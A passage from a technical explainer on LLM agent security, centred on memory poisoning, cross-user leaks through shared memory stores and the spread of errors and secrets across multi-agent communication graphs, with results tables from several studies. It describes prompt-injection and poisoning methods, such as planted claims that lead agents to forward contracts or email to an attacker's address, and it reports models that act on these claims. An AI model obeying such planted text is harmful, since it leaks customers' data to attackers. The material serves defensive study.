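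Cleaning the custom instructions blocks only this route of attack. Backslash Security points out that Context7 also relies on external documentation, which others could compromise or manipulate. An agent that reads such documentation while holding credentials and internet access would remain exposed.

### Small catalogues and tools on demand

An agent often needs all three ingredients to be useful, which makes it hard to reduce the risk by giving each agent fewer tools. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, observes that agents in enterprises often have all three and notes the tension between utility and safety. If the support agent loses its ticket tool, an employee has to copy each customer's error report by hand. If it loses the invoice tool, someone else must answer billing questions.

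Dividing the work among specialised agents keeps those functions but requires more handovers. If a customer asks about an invoice and a software fault in the same email, the billing agent and the technical agent both need part of the message. Passing free text between them can recreate the paths the company meant to remove, while a fixed form may have no field for the detail that explains the fault. A small catalogue is still worthwhile where a tool is rarely needed, because an agent without access to invoices can't leak them directly, whatever instructions an email contains. Removing a tool that the agent uses in half its cases mostly moves the work to a person or another agent.

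A host can also load tools on demand, starting with a short list and adding a tool when the task calls for it. This keeps a poisoned description out of the context window until the host loads that tool, but it doesn't by itself close any of the 60 paths. The agent can read an email, load the records tool, and then load the reply tool, while the instruction planted in the email stays in the context window. That instruction can even cause the model to request the missing tools. Over a whole session, the agent can reach every tool the host allows it to load.

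The host can reduce the set of paths only by refusing some tools based on what the agent has already done. Meta describes a one-way switch that does this. The agent first uses the internet without access to private data. The host then disables communication as it gives the agent access to internal systems. Communication must stay disabled for the rest of the session because text from the internet remains in the context window.

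At the support desk, the host could let the agent read an email and open the customer's record, then refuse to load any tool that sends data. A person or a new session with a fresh context window would have to send the reply. If the first session passes free text to the new one, that text can include the planted instruction.

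## Memory stores: leaks and planted instructions across sessions and users

A memory store is designed to carry text from one session to the next. The support agent has not had one so far, and the host discards the context window after each reply, so an instruction planted in Monday's email can't reach Thursday's case. But a customer who writes for the fourth time about the same fault has to explain it again. If the company adds a memory store to spare customers this, Monday's instruction can reappear on Thursday in a case the attacker knows nothing about.

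### The memory cycle

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for poisoned memories, describe memory as a cycle of writing and retrieving. After session t, the memory system updates the store:

M_t = U(M_(t−1), τ_t)

Here M_(t−1) is the store as the previous session left it, and τ_t is the record of session t, which includes the user's request, the tool calls, their results and the final reply. Before a session begins, the system searches the store:

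c_t = ρ(M_(t−1), x_t)

The new request is x_t, and c_t is the text that the host adds to it before the model runs. The store starts empty, so M_0 = ∅.

The operation U varies widely between systems. Some keep notes on the whole session, while others use a language model to extract a few facts, merge them with older entries or link them in a graph. The search ρ often ranks entries by how similar their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) are to the request's embedding.

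The record τ_t contains tool results as well as conversation. If the support agent opens a contract to answer a question, part of that contract can be saved in the memory store, where the records server no longer controls access to it.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four events that lead an agent to write to long-term memory. A text may contain an explicit request to remember something. The system prompt may include an instruction to save whatever seems useful. The host may condense a long conversation when space runs out, and some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. An attacker needs an explicit command only in the first case. In the others, a false statement that looks worth keeping can be enough, such as a claim in a document that staff normally re-enter their passwords on a certain outside site. Planting such content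 so that it influences later sessions is called memory poisoning.

### Write, retrieve, act

A poisoned memory does harm only if the system writes it, retrieves it in a later session, and the model then acts on it. The overall success rate is therefore

P(success) = P(write) × P(retrieve, given write) × P(act, given write and retrieve)

The rates multiply because each one counts only the cases that got through the previous stage. In an example with invented rates, an attacker emails the support desk that copies of contracts should now also go to an outside address. The agent stores this claim in 80 out of 100 attempts. When a customer later asks about a contract, the search returns the claim in half of those 80 cases, which leaves 40. The model acts on it in 40 per cent of those, so 16 attempts succeed. A company that measured only how often the agent stored the claim would put its risk at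 80 per cent instead of 16.

The 16 per cent applies to only one later email. Once written, the entry stays in the store, and each further question about a contract has a 20 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.4) of triggering it. Over ten such questions, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent, if the ten are independent. Multiplied by the 80 per cent chance of writing the entry, this gives 71 per cent. Real cases aren't independent, since the same entry and model will tend to produce the same result again. Even so, the share of later tasks that an attack affects and the share of attacks that ever work are different quantities, and both appear in the studies below.

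### Getting into the store

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured write rates of up to 99.8 per cent using a single reusable template. They tested it on 700 pairs, each matching a document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, with an attacker's goal. In 500 pairs, the goal was to change how the assistant talks, for instance by inventing a preference for a brand. In the other 200, it was to change what the agent does with its tools, such as where it uploads files.

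The researchers tested six models in two arrangements. In one, the model wrote to memory itself through a tool, and in the other, a separate memory manager read the conversation and decided what to save. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the false memory reached the store.

| Model | Conversation goals, model writes | Conversation goals, manager writes | Action goals, model writes | Action goals, manager writes |
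|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

GPT-5.5's 99.8 per cent rate comes from the arrangement and type of goal that suited the attacker best. With a memory manager and an action goal, the model's rate was less than half that.

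Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three public chat websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so these are not general success rates. But the results show that the problem also occurs outside the test software.

How often poisoned content enters memory also depends on the agent software around the model. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. On average, OpenClaw stored the poisoned content in 34 per cent of cases and HERMES in 67 per cent. The paper calls this the attack success rate, although nothing harmful has happened at that point. HERMES saves more readily and condenses its memory at only 2,200 characters. The gap was widest for false facts that contained no command,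 which OpenClaw stored in 8 per cent of cases and HERMES in 65 per cent.

Two studies seem to contradict each other about GPT-5.6 Luna. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested 29 hosted models in October 2026 with a document that posed as a compliance rule and told the agent to forward all email to an outside auditor. The user asked the agent to look up the company's compliance rules and save them, which made the attacker's task easier. Luna called the save tool in all ten runs but never stored the attacker's address. In MemoryDojo, which used an ordinary poisoned text with the same model, the poison was in the store after 61 to 99 per cent of runs, depending on the memory system.

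The difference comes mainly from which component writes to memory. Leong's agent wrote through a tool, so the model could leave out the attacker's address. In MemoryDojo, the memory system processes the full record of each session after it ends, including the poisoned tool result. A model that declines to save a suspicious rule gives no protection if other software saves it anyway. The scoring widens the gap because Leong counted only entries that named the attacker's address, while Yang and colleagues also counted fragments of the poison.

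In Pulipaka's test, however, the separate manager stored less than the models did, so leaving memory writing to the model may not be the better choice. The difference probably comes from how selective the software is. The manager saves only what seems worth keeping. In MemoryDojo, the 61 per cent figure was for Mem0, which extracts individual facts. A-MEM and Graphiti, which keep notes or episodes of the session, had 98 per cent or more.

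### Coming back in a later session

Yang and colleagues built 155 task sequences covering office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Each task ran in a fresh context window, and only the memory store and the working environment carried over. The attacker's only action was to append one text to one tool result. In 93 of the sequences, all tasks came from the same kind of work. For these, the researchers tested a plain poisoned text and an optimised version, which another model had improved through repeated trials in a separate environment. The table shows results for the optimised version against GPT-5.6 Luna, in per cent.

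| Memory system | Poison in the store | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98 | 93 | 47 | 44 | 71 |
| Graphiti | 100 | 31 | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| Letta | 96 | 72 | 64 | 46 | 51 |
| Mem0 | 77 | 72 | 29 | 21 | 40 |
| Memora | 99 | 93 | 32 | 30 | 67 |

The retrieval rate covers every later task, including those in runs where the poison never reached the store, so multiplying it by the rate of action gives the share of tasks affected. For A-MEM, that share is 44 per cent (93 per cent of 47 per cent).

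Graphiti always stored the poison but was still the safest of the five. It keeps full episodes, but its search returns short facts about how things relate. In one banking run the researchers inspected, the store contained the poison word for word, but the search did not return it.

Letta and A-MEM had nearly the same share of affected tasks, but the poison worked in fewer runs on Letta. When it did work on Letta, it kept working from one task to the next. Letta's core memory supplies the same context to every session, which would explain this persistence.

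Optimisation also changed when the attack took effect. The agent was more likely to obey the plain text in the session where it first read it than in a typical later session. With the optimised text on A-MEM, it obeyed in 19 per cent of first sessions and 44 per cent of later tasks. A security test that ends with the first session would miss most of the cases where the agent obeys.

Retrieval of a false memory depends heavily on the topic of the request. When Pulipaka and colleagues asked about something related to the false memory, their manager retrieved it in 90 to 98 per cent of cases, compared with 3 to 18 per cent for unrelated requests. The lower rate is less reassuring for a support desk than for a personal assistant, because most emails to a support desk concern the same few subjects. If an attacker plants a false memory in an email about invoices, there is a good chance that the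 next question about invoices will retrieve it.

For the same reason, a tiny part of the store can account for much of what the agent reads. In 31 of the MemoryDojo sequences, the researchers first filled the store with an average of 48 harmless conversations. The attacker still contributed only one text, but the search returned it or its descendants in 44 per cent of later tasks on Memora and 38 per cent on A-MEM, because few of the harmless conversations resembled the new request.

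The long history weakened the attack. The attack affected no more than about 5 per cent of later tasks on any system. On Letta, retrieval fell from 56 to 8 per cent and the attack stopped working. But on Memora, the poison still succeeded at least once in 45 per cent of runs. A company that tests its agent with an empty store will therefore overestimate how often poison works. It could also rank the memory systems wrongly, since Letta went from one of the worst results to the best.

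### Acting on a memory

The six models in *Hidden in Memory* acted on a false memory about tools in 60 to 89 per cent of cases once it was in the context window and the task was related to it. (The paper's introduction calls this range a retrieval rate, but the results table shows that it is the rate of action after retrieval.) Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate but still acted on the memory in 60 per cent of cases. Its overall risk was small because so few false memories got into the store. With a memory manager, its rates of 5.5 per cent for writing, 94 per cent for retrieval and 60 per cent for action multiply to about 3 per cent, in line with the lowest overall rate that Pulipaka and colleagues report. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives about 35 per cent.

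The text most likely to be saved to memory may be less likely to influence a later session. On OpenClaw, Dash and colleagues found that an instruction tied to a likely reply from the user, such as "yes", reached the store in 68 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent for a direct command to remember something. Once stored, however, the direct command influenced a later session in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for the instruction tied to a reply. Overall, the two were about equally effective, at 8 and 9 per cent.

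HERMES places a snapshot of its memory in the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43 per cent for HERMES and 5 per cent for OpenClaw. This is a large difference for two agents running the same model, but the result rests on that one model, and many of the test cases gave the agent the poisoned text directly instead of letting a tool fetch it.

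Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, studied an office assistant that reads email and calendar invitations, a case closer to the support desk. They tested five memory agents with four models. In one scenario, an email gives a new address for a colleague, and the assistant uses it when the user later asks to write to that colleague. About 98 per cent of the planted messages reached the store, and the average activation rate on a later, harmless request was about 60 per cent. Of the five agents, ExpeL had the lowest rates, from 28 to 63 per cent depending on the model, because it treats memories as examples of earlier work rather than established facts.

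In Leong's tests, seven of the 29 models sent the confidential email to the attacker in at least nine out of ten runs, and eleven more did so at least once. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did in 40 runs each, although they usually had the attacker's address in memory. These results seem to show that some models store a bad instruction and then refuse to follow it, but for GPT-5.4 that is hard to reconcile with Pulipaka's finding that the model acted on 83 per cent of related memories about tools.

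The task explains the zeros, because Leong had asked only for a draft and provided no project news to put in it. The three models sent only one email to anyone in 120 runs. In a follow-up, the user supplied the news and asked the agent to send the message. GPT-5.4 then copied in the attacker in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 and Haiku in 6. The follow-up changed both the content and the permission to send, so it can't show which mattered. It does show that a low attack rate is weak evidence of safety when the task gives the agent no reason to send an email.

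The wording of the entry seems to matter too. In the follow-up runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku, leaks occurred in 11 of the 17 runs where the model had stored a plain instruction to forward email, and in none of the 23 where it had stored a warning, a note to verify the rule first, or nothing about the address. Leong calls this an association because the model chose the wording itself.

An earlier version of the study had reported much lower rates because a fault in the memory tool discarded the attacker's rule and stored only a label. When Leong put the fault back in, GPT-5.1 leaked nothing in ten runs. Without the fault, on the same day, it leaked in all ten. Testers who see low leak rates should check that the memory works.

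### How poison copies itself

If the support agent retrieves the false rule about contract copies and follows it, the session record will show that it sent a contract to the outside address. The memory system may then save this as the company's usual practice. The next search can return both the attacker's claim and an apparent precedent for it.

Yang and colleagues traced such copies. They left retrieved memories out of the session record, so a copy could come only from the agent's words and actions or from new tool results. Even so, with the optimised text on A-MEM, 63 per cent of poisoned retrievals included at least one later copy, and 13 per cent contained only copies. Deleting the original entry would not have helped in those cases.

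Agents that write their own procedures could make this worse. Dash and colleagues point out that HERMES revises a procedure after using it and treats steps that ran without an error as sound. A step that secretly sends data to an attacker produces no error, so HERMES would treat it as sound too. This risk follows directly from how the agent learns, but Dash and colleagues did not measure how a poisoned procedure develops over time.

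### When several users share a store

Neither formula in the memory cycle has a term for the user, so the company has to add the boundary between customers itself. Without that boundary, a customer whose session writes to M can influence what the agent reads when another customer's request searches M.

The best-known attack on such a store is MINJA, which Dong and colleagues published in 2025. The attacker only sends ordinary-looking queries, which lead the agent to create and save malicious records. Torres and colleagues consider the attack impractical because the attacker must interact with the agent directly, and an outsider would need the user's credentials to do so. This is a fair objection for a personal assistant, but anyone can write to a support desk, so an attacker can plant records from their own account and the shared store can then pass them to other users' sessions.

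In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise two other objections to MINJA. It needs a poisoned text tailored to each question the attacker wants to influence, and it assumes that the agent stores what it receives more or less unchanged. They make the same objections to MemoryGraft, a 2025 attack by Srivastava and He that plants false records of earlier successes for the agent to imitate. Many real memory systems extract facts and rewrite them, which can separate the attacker's instruction from the words meant to retrieve it.

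Wang and colleagues designed their own attack to survive this. They put the instruction and a trigger phrase in one connected statement, which the system tends to keep together, and make the phrase resemble a name, because rewriting usually preserves names. The entry has no effect until a request contains the phrase. Their best success rate was 95 per cent. They mention workplace assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Tag in Slack as a possible setting for the attack, because one agent accumulates context for all the members of a channel. A single compromised account could be enough to plant an entry that influences the channel's other members.

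Selective memory does little to stop simpler attacks, which need no secret trigger. The plain text in MemoryDojo reached the store in 61 per cent of runs on Mem0, and a false statement about a colleague's new address is the kind of detail that an extractor should keep. However, MemoryDojo did not separate users, and Dash and colleagues explicitly excluded shared stores, so there is less evidence on attacks from one user to another than on attacks from one session to a later one.

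Data can also leak from the store to a user. A customer could ask the support agent how it solved a certain fault for others. The search retrieves entries about that fault from any customer's case, and the host puts them into the context window. Another customer's name or address then stays out of the reply only if the model omits it. This leak requires no planted instruction, and the customer might not intend it. MemLeak, the study of a pooled store mentioned at the beginning, traced disclosures between users to this kind of search.

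Harmless entries can also mislead the agent. If one large customer has agreed to pay within 60 days, the agent may save "customers have 60 days to pay" and give the next customer the wrong deadline. *No Attacker Needed* demonstrates the same type of error with the two meanings of "last year". The error gets more likely when a memory system shortens an entry and drops the words that limited it to one customer.

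### One store, a filter, or many stores

| Design | What keeps customers apart | How it can fail | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared store | Only the model's discretion | Any customer's text can leak into another's case or steer it | Nothing, since every lesson is available in every case |
| Shared store with a filter on each search | An owner label on every entry | A search skips the filter, a label is wrong, or an entry combines two customers' data | Lessons from other customers' cases |
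| Separate store for each customer | The host opens one customer's store and no other | The host opens the wrong store | The same lessons, plus the effort of running many stores |

A filter seems the obvious compromise, because the company can keep one database and restrict each search to one customer's entries. The search has to apply the filter before it ranks the entries. If it first picks the ten closest matches from all customers and then removes those that belong to others, the customer's own notes may not be among the ten.

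Merging entries can also leak data between customers. Memory systems combine similar entries to save space, and two customers who report the same fault produce similar entries. If the system labels the combined entry as belonging to one of them, that customer can receive details about the other even when the filter works perfectly. The system must therefore merge, link and summarise only entries that belong to the same customer.

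Separate stores prevent this without relying on every search being correct, but the host must open the right store. As with case handles, the host has to choose it using the customer's verified identity, so customers would need to sign in.

No arrangement of memory stores protects a customer from malicious content in their own entries. A customer may forward an error report that someone else wrote, and any instruction in it is then saved in the customer's own store. Wang and colleagues describe this attack on agents that strictly separate users. The damage is limited to that one customer.

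The company can recover some of the lost lessons by keeping a second, shared store for knowledge about its products. Customers' emails would never go there directly. An employee would write or approve each entry and remove anything that applies to only one customer.

### Checking what the agent writes

An employee could also approve the customers' own entries, but that would add at least one decision for almost every email. False entries are also hard to recognise. "The customer's accounts department has a new address" looks normal, and the only way to check it is to ask the customer through another channel. Approval makes more sense for the few entries that could change where data or money goes.

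Torres and colleagues tested automatic approval. In the middle version of their defence, AM-Sentry, a language model scores each proposed entry between 0 and 1 for its origin, trustworthiness, type and usefulness. Ordinary code then calculates two values:

benefit = 0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × trust

risk = type × (1 − origin)

The code admits an entry if its benefit is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1.0. If it comes from an untrusted email, which has an origin score of 0.2, its risk is 0.8 and the code rejects it. The same instruction from a client's email, which has an origin score of 0.5, has a risk of 0.5, so the code admits it if its benefit is above 0.4.

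Contact information has a type score of only 0.1, so its risk can never exceed 0.1, even if the source is completely unknown. If the model rates the new address as essential, the benefit is at least 0.6. The formula therefore lets through a false change of address, which is the example the researchers use to explain their attack. This probably contributed to the middle version's weak results. With GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at least 70 per cent of the planted messages still reached the store.

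The strictest version checks each entry against seven questions and rejects it immediately if it could change the agent's behaviour. A second model then checks for signs that the entry has manipulated the first model. These checks reduced the share of poisoned entries that reached the store to an average of 15 per cent for three of the four models. The small Llama 3.1 8B couldn't handle the long checklist and admitted 77 per cent. A further screen at retrieval brought the overall attack success rate below 12 per cent for the three models and to 20 per cent for Llama.

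The loss of usefulness looked small. In a test based on a simulated working week, A-MEM's scores for matching the correct answers fell by no more than about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A support desk would probably lose more, because the strict version treats information from outsiders as untrusted and the retrieval screen drops claims from them that it can't verify. That policy is sensible for an office assistant, but nearly everything a support agent needs to remember comes from outsiders.

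Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who did not know about the defence, but attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often. Pulipaka and colleagues optimised a system prompt that told the model not to form memories from outside documents. The prompt cut the write rate for conversation goals on Kimi K2.6 from 95 to 6 per cent, but the rate rose back to 65 per cent when they let the attacker's text adapt to it. On GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 1 to 15 per cent, so the defence kept most of its effect there.

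Prompt injection detectors miss many poisoned memories because the text often contains no instruction. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested found 68 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless texts. It found 84 per cent of attacks with recognisable signs of manipulation, but 43 per cent of those phrased as ordinary information. The drop was steeper in Torres's test, where a detector based on ChatGPT recognised 85 per cent of the messages that gave orders and 6 per cent of those that made false statements or polite requests.

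Larger models may do better. Leong asked three leading models to judge the false compliance rule, and each flagged it in 50 of 50 trials with no false alarms, while two small models never flagged it. But all 50 trials used the same document, so the result covers only one attack.

### Labels, expiry and blocked recall

A provenance label records where an entry came from. Dash and colleagues recommend such labels because a false procedure can look exactly like a true one, and its source may be the only difference. Labels take little space to store, but they help only if the system acts on them.

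Showing the label to the model may not be enough. Leong prefaced every recalled memory with a notice that it came from a sandbox and had not been validated. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each still sent the email to the attacker in all 50 runs, as they had without the notice. A firm rule in the system prompt against following forwarding instructions from memory stopped this completely in GPT-5.1 but had no effect on GPT-4.1 mini. The label is more dependable if the host's code checks it, for instance to refuse any email address that the agent knows only from an outside message.

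Leong tried something similar on three open-weight models. Before the model saw a recalled entry, a filter removed forwarding rules and any email address that the user hadn't mentioned in the current request. This cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero. Leong acknowledges that an attacker could get round the filter by disguising the address. The filter would also remove a correct address that the user had asked the agent to remember.

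Expiry dates limit how long an entry can do harm, but they work badly against copies. Suppose the support agent deletes entries after 30 days. If it follows the attacker's claim on day 29 and records doing so, that record lasts until day 59 and may lead to another before then. To prevent this, a new entry would have to inherit the earliest expiry date of everything the agent read while creating it, but then legitimate notes based on old ones would also be deleted early. Expiry also works poorly when an entry's age is a bad guide to its value. The company can safely forget a question about last month's delivery, but it still needs to remember a customer's accessibility needs after 30 days.

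Switching off recall is the most drastic measure. When Leong removed the recall tool, the attack failed completely on eight of nine open-weight models. But GPT-5.1 leaked in 74 of 99 runs, because it searched the company's documents instead, found the original false rule and followed it. When Leong also removed the document search, there were no leaks in 285 runs. So a company that finds poison in its memory store also has to find the source, which at the support desk could be an old email in a mailbox that the agent can still open.

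A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within certain limits can succeed, which is more than a good test result offers. Leong's overview of the field lists one for agent memory, by Sharma, but Leong's comparison did not include it. Any such proof depends on its assumptions about the attacker. For example, if it assumes that only a few entries in the store are bad, the copying seen in MemoryDojo is a problem, because one planted text can become enough bad entries to exceed that limit without further action by the attacker.

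The company could avoid much of this by storing less free text. For each customer who signs in, ordinary code could save the product version, preferred language and open ticket numbers in fixed fields, none of which can hold a sentence about where to send contracts. But customers would notice that the agent no longer remembers what they have already tried, such as restarting the machine three times, unless an employee adds a note.

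## Communication graphs: how connections between agents spread errors and secrets

A planted instruction can spread without a memory store. If the agent that reads it writes to another agent, the instruction can enter the second agent's context window during the same task, and that agent may have different tools. Suppose the company divides its support desk among five agents. An intake agent reads the email, a records agent looks up customers, a billing agent handles invoices, a ticket agent reports faults to the engineers, and a reply agent writes back. No single agent now has every tool needed for a theft, so the damage an attacker can do depends on which agents may write to which.

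### Nodes, edges and two kinds of harm

In a communication graph, each node is an agent, and a directed edge from one agent to another means that the first may send messages to the second. The graph's shape is called its topology. In a chain, each agent exchanges messages only with the agents directly before and after it. In a star, every message goes through one coordinator. A tree repeats that pattern in levels, with a coordinator above team leaders, who are above workers. In a fully connected graph, every agent can write to every other. With five agents and two-way links, the chain, the star and the tree each have 8 directed edges, and the fully connected graph has 20.

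These edges can carry two kinds of harm. A bad instruction or false claim spreads from the intake agent and does damage when it reaches an agent that acts on it. A customer's address starts at the records agent and does damage when it reaches the ticket agent, whose output every engineer can read. An error usually spreads only if each agent along the way accepts it or at least repeats it, whereas a secret only has to reach the wrong agent once, even if that agent doesn't accept it or act on it. A graph that slows one of these harms may therefore do little against the other.

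### How far a secret travels

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, measured how private data leaks through different graphs. Their framework, MAMA (Multi-Agent Memory Attack), gives one agent an invented document, such as an adoption certificate with a country, a child's name, a date of birth and an identifier. All the agents then discuss a general question on the same subject, for example what the identifier on an adoption certificate is for. They can answer it without the private details. One agent is the attacker and asks for information as though the task required it. (An openly hostile version often made the models refuse, so the researchers used the politer one.)

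The discussion lasts up to ten rounds. In each round, every agent reads its own last answer and memory note and its neighbours' last answers, then writes a new answer. At the end, the researchers counted how many of 104 private details appeared in the attacker's final output or, as judged by another model, could be inferred from it. They tested groups of four, five and six agents, and the table gives the average leakage for six, in per cent. The "star with rim" is a star whose outer agents can also write to their neighbours.

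| Graph | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Star with rim | 23.6 | 15.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Star | 23.2 | 16.4 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Ring | 17.0 | 12.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Tree | 15.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Chain | 13.0 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

For Llama and DeepSeek, the fully connected graph leaked most and the chain least. Liu and colleagues see broadly the same pattern in the two GPT models, but the GPT-4o mini results don't clearly support this. With that model, the tree leaked most, and most of the differences between graphs were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The choice of model also mattered more than the choice of graph, since GPT-4o leaked less in its worst graph than Llama did in its best. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to how much current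 models leak.

The results for particular positions are more useful to a builder. In a chain of six Llama agents with the secret at one end, an attacker next to the target recovered 21.8 per cent of the details. Recovery fell to 13.5 per cent at two steps, 6.4 at three, 3.5 at four and 1.3 at five. In a ring, it fell from 29.5 per cent for neighbours to 6.1 per cent for agents on opposite sides. In a star, leakage between the coordinator and an outer agent was 26 to 31 per cent, depending on which held the secret, compared with 13 per cent between two outer agents.

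Distance seems to explain most of the difference between graphs. Neighbours in the fully connected graph leaked 22 to 28 per cent, no more than neighbours in the ring, the star or the chain, but the extra links left no agent far from the secret. All pairs in a fully connected graph are equivalent, so the spread from 22 to 28 also shows roughly how noisy the measurements are. The company should therefore focus more on the shortest route from the records agent to the ticket agent than on the total number of links. It should also avoid using the agent that reads strangers' email as the coordinator.

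Most of the leakage happened in the first two or three rounds, and little leaked after the fourth. Times and places leaked most readily, names much less, and regulated identifiers such as social security numbers hardly at all. The low rate for regulated identifiers is somewhat reassuring, but places can include home addresses. Leakage at a real support desk could easily be higher, because a billing agent needs some private details to answer a question about an invoice, while the experiment gave the agents no reason to pass any on.

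### The epidemic threshold

Errors invite a comparison with disease, because an agent that accepts a false claim can pass it to its neighbours, who may pass it on again. Network epidemiology has a standard result on when such an infection dies out. Let x_i be the probability that agent i currently holds the error and repeats it. While few agents hold it,

dx_i/dt = β Σ_j A_ij x_j − δ x_i

β is the rate at which an error crosses one link, δ is the rate at which an agent corrects itself, and A is the adjacency matrix, where A_ij is 1 if agent j can write to agent i and 0 otherwise. The model is called mean-field because it tracks a probability for each agent and ignores correlations between the agents' states.

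If λ is the largest eigenvalue of A, the fastest-growing pattern of infection grows at rate βλ − δ. The error therefore dies out when β/δ is below 1/λ and spreads when it is above. The thresholds for five agents with two-way links are as follows.

| Graph | Links | λ | Threshold 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| Tree with three levels | 4 | 1.85 | 0.54 |
| Star | 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
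| Ring | 5 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Fully connected | 10 | 4.00 | 0.25 |

If β/δ is 0.3, an error dies out in the first four graphs but spreads in the fully connected one. The star has a lower threshold than the chain, with the same number of links. An error at the coordinator can reach four agents in one step, and each of them can send it back in the next. This gives four routes back to the coordinator in two steps, or a factor of two per step, which is the star's eigenvalue.

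The analogy has limits, and one of them affects many real systems. The threshold describes whether an error can sustain itself, but a company usually needs to know whether an error can reach the final agent. Suppose the five support agents form a one-way pipeline, in which each agent writes only to the next. No message can return to an earlier agent, so λ is zero and the formula gives no finite threshold. Errors can't multiply in this pipeline, but a false claim by the intake agent can still reach the reply agent.

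The comparison with disease is also weak on recovery, because people tend to get over an infection, while a message stays in an agent's context window until the host removes it. If nothing prompts an agent to check the claim, δ is close to zero and β/δ exceeds the threshold in every two-way graph. Chance also matters much more among five agents than in a city. Unlike a virus, an attacker can tailor the wording of an instruction to a particular agent. The threshold also doesn't apply to secrets, since an agent can't recover from having disclosed an address.

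### Good evidence uses the same links

Agents are linked so that they can correct each other, though the thresholds alone seem to favour as few links as possible. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, draft of July 2026) combines correction and contagion in one model.

For errors, they follow a single false claim. An agent that receives it may adopt and repeat it, or reject it, and an agent that has adopted it may later correct itself. When all agents and links are alike, the condition for an error to spread becomes

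R = q × τ × λ > 1

where q is the chance that an agent that receives the claim adopts it, and τ is the amount of exposure that one link delivers while the sender keeps repeating it. An agent that has already checked the claim counts as less susceptible, which lowers q.

The model for good evidence is a simple vote. Each agent has one private opinion, hears one from each neighbour and follows the majority. Each opinion is right with probability p, independently of the others. With p at 0.65, an agent alone is right 65 per cent of the time. Majority voting raises this to about 72 per cent for five agents in a ring, who each count three opinions including their own, and to about 76 per cent for five fully connected agents. Moving from the ring to full connection therefore adds less than five percentage points of accuracy but doubles λ.

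If each agent in a graph has at least k neighbours, λ is at least k. So if the accuracy target requires k neighbours per agent and q × τ × k is 1 or more, no graph can both meet the target and keep errors from spreading. Niu and colleagues give an example with 32 agents, a p of 0.65 and a τ of 0.12, where reaching 90 per cent accuracy takes 16 neighbours per agent. The table assumes that every agent has the same number of neighbours.

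| Chance of adopting the claim (q) | Neighbours needed for accuracy | Neighbours at which R reaches 1 | Workable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 | 50, more than 32 agents can have | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 16 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 16 | 12.5 | None |

The vote is probably the weakest part of the model. Agents that run on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes, so sixteen of them don't provide sixteen independent opinions. Niu and colleagues acknowledge this. Correlated opinions would raise the number of neighbours needed and could make the target impossible to reach.

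The result also depends on how much agents are assumed to send. If every new link carries as much as the old ones, more links mean more exposure. If each sender instead divides a fixed amount among its recipients, each link carries less as links are added, and R equals q times that amount, whatever the shape of the graph. A company that adds a link between two agents could therefore offset some of the risk by limiting the total each agent may send.

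The researchers ran 21,000 simulations with 32 agents and counted a cascade when at least seven agents adopted the error. With q at 1/3 and a fixed exposure per link, cascades occurred in 4.6 per cent of runs at an R of 0.64 and in 19.6 per cent at 1.20. Errors therefore sometimes spread well below the threshold and usually died out slightly above it. In a group of this size, 1/λ can help compare risks, but staying below it does not rule out a cascade.

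They also tested six instances of grok-4.3 on 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers, after planting one false answer. On average, 0.67 neighbours adopted it right away when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when each had four and 1.67 when each had five. In the 12 questions they followed to the end, the error reached 20 per cent of the other agents in the sparsest graph and 33 per cent in the other two graphs.

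Anyone could have calculated the first three numbers in advance. The prompt displayed a reliability of 0.80 for the false report and a reliability for each agent's own source. In all 420 decisions, the model chose the higher number, or answered that it was unsure when they were equal. Two of the six private sources, or one third, were below 0.80, and one third of two, four and five neighbours is 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67. The experiment shows that grok-4.3 can follow the rule and that more neighbours mean more exposure. As Niu and colleagues say, it doesn't show how readily agents believe one another when no score is displayed.

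### Is division into agents a defence?

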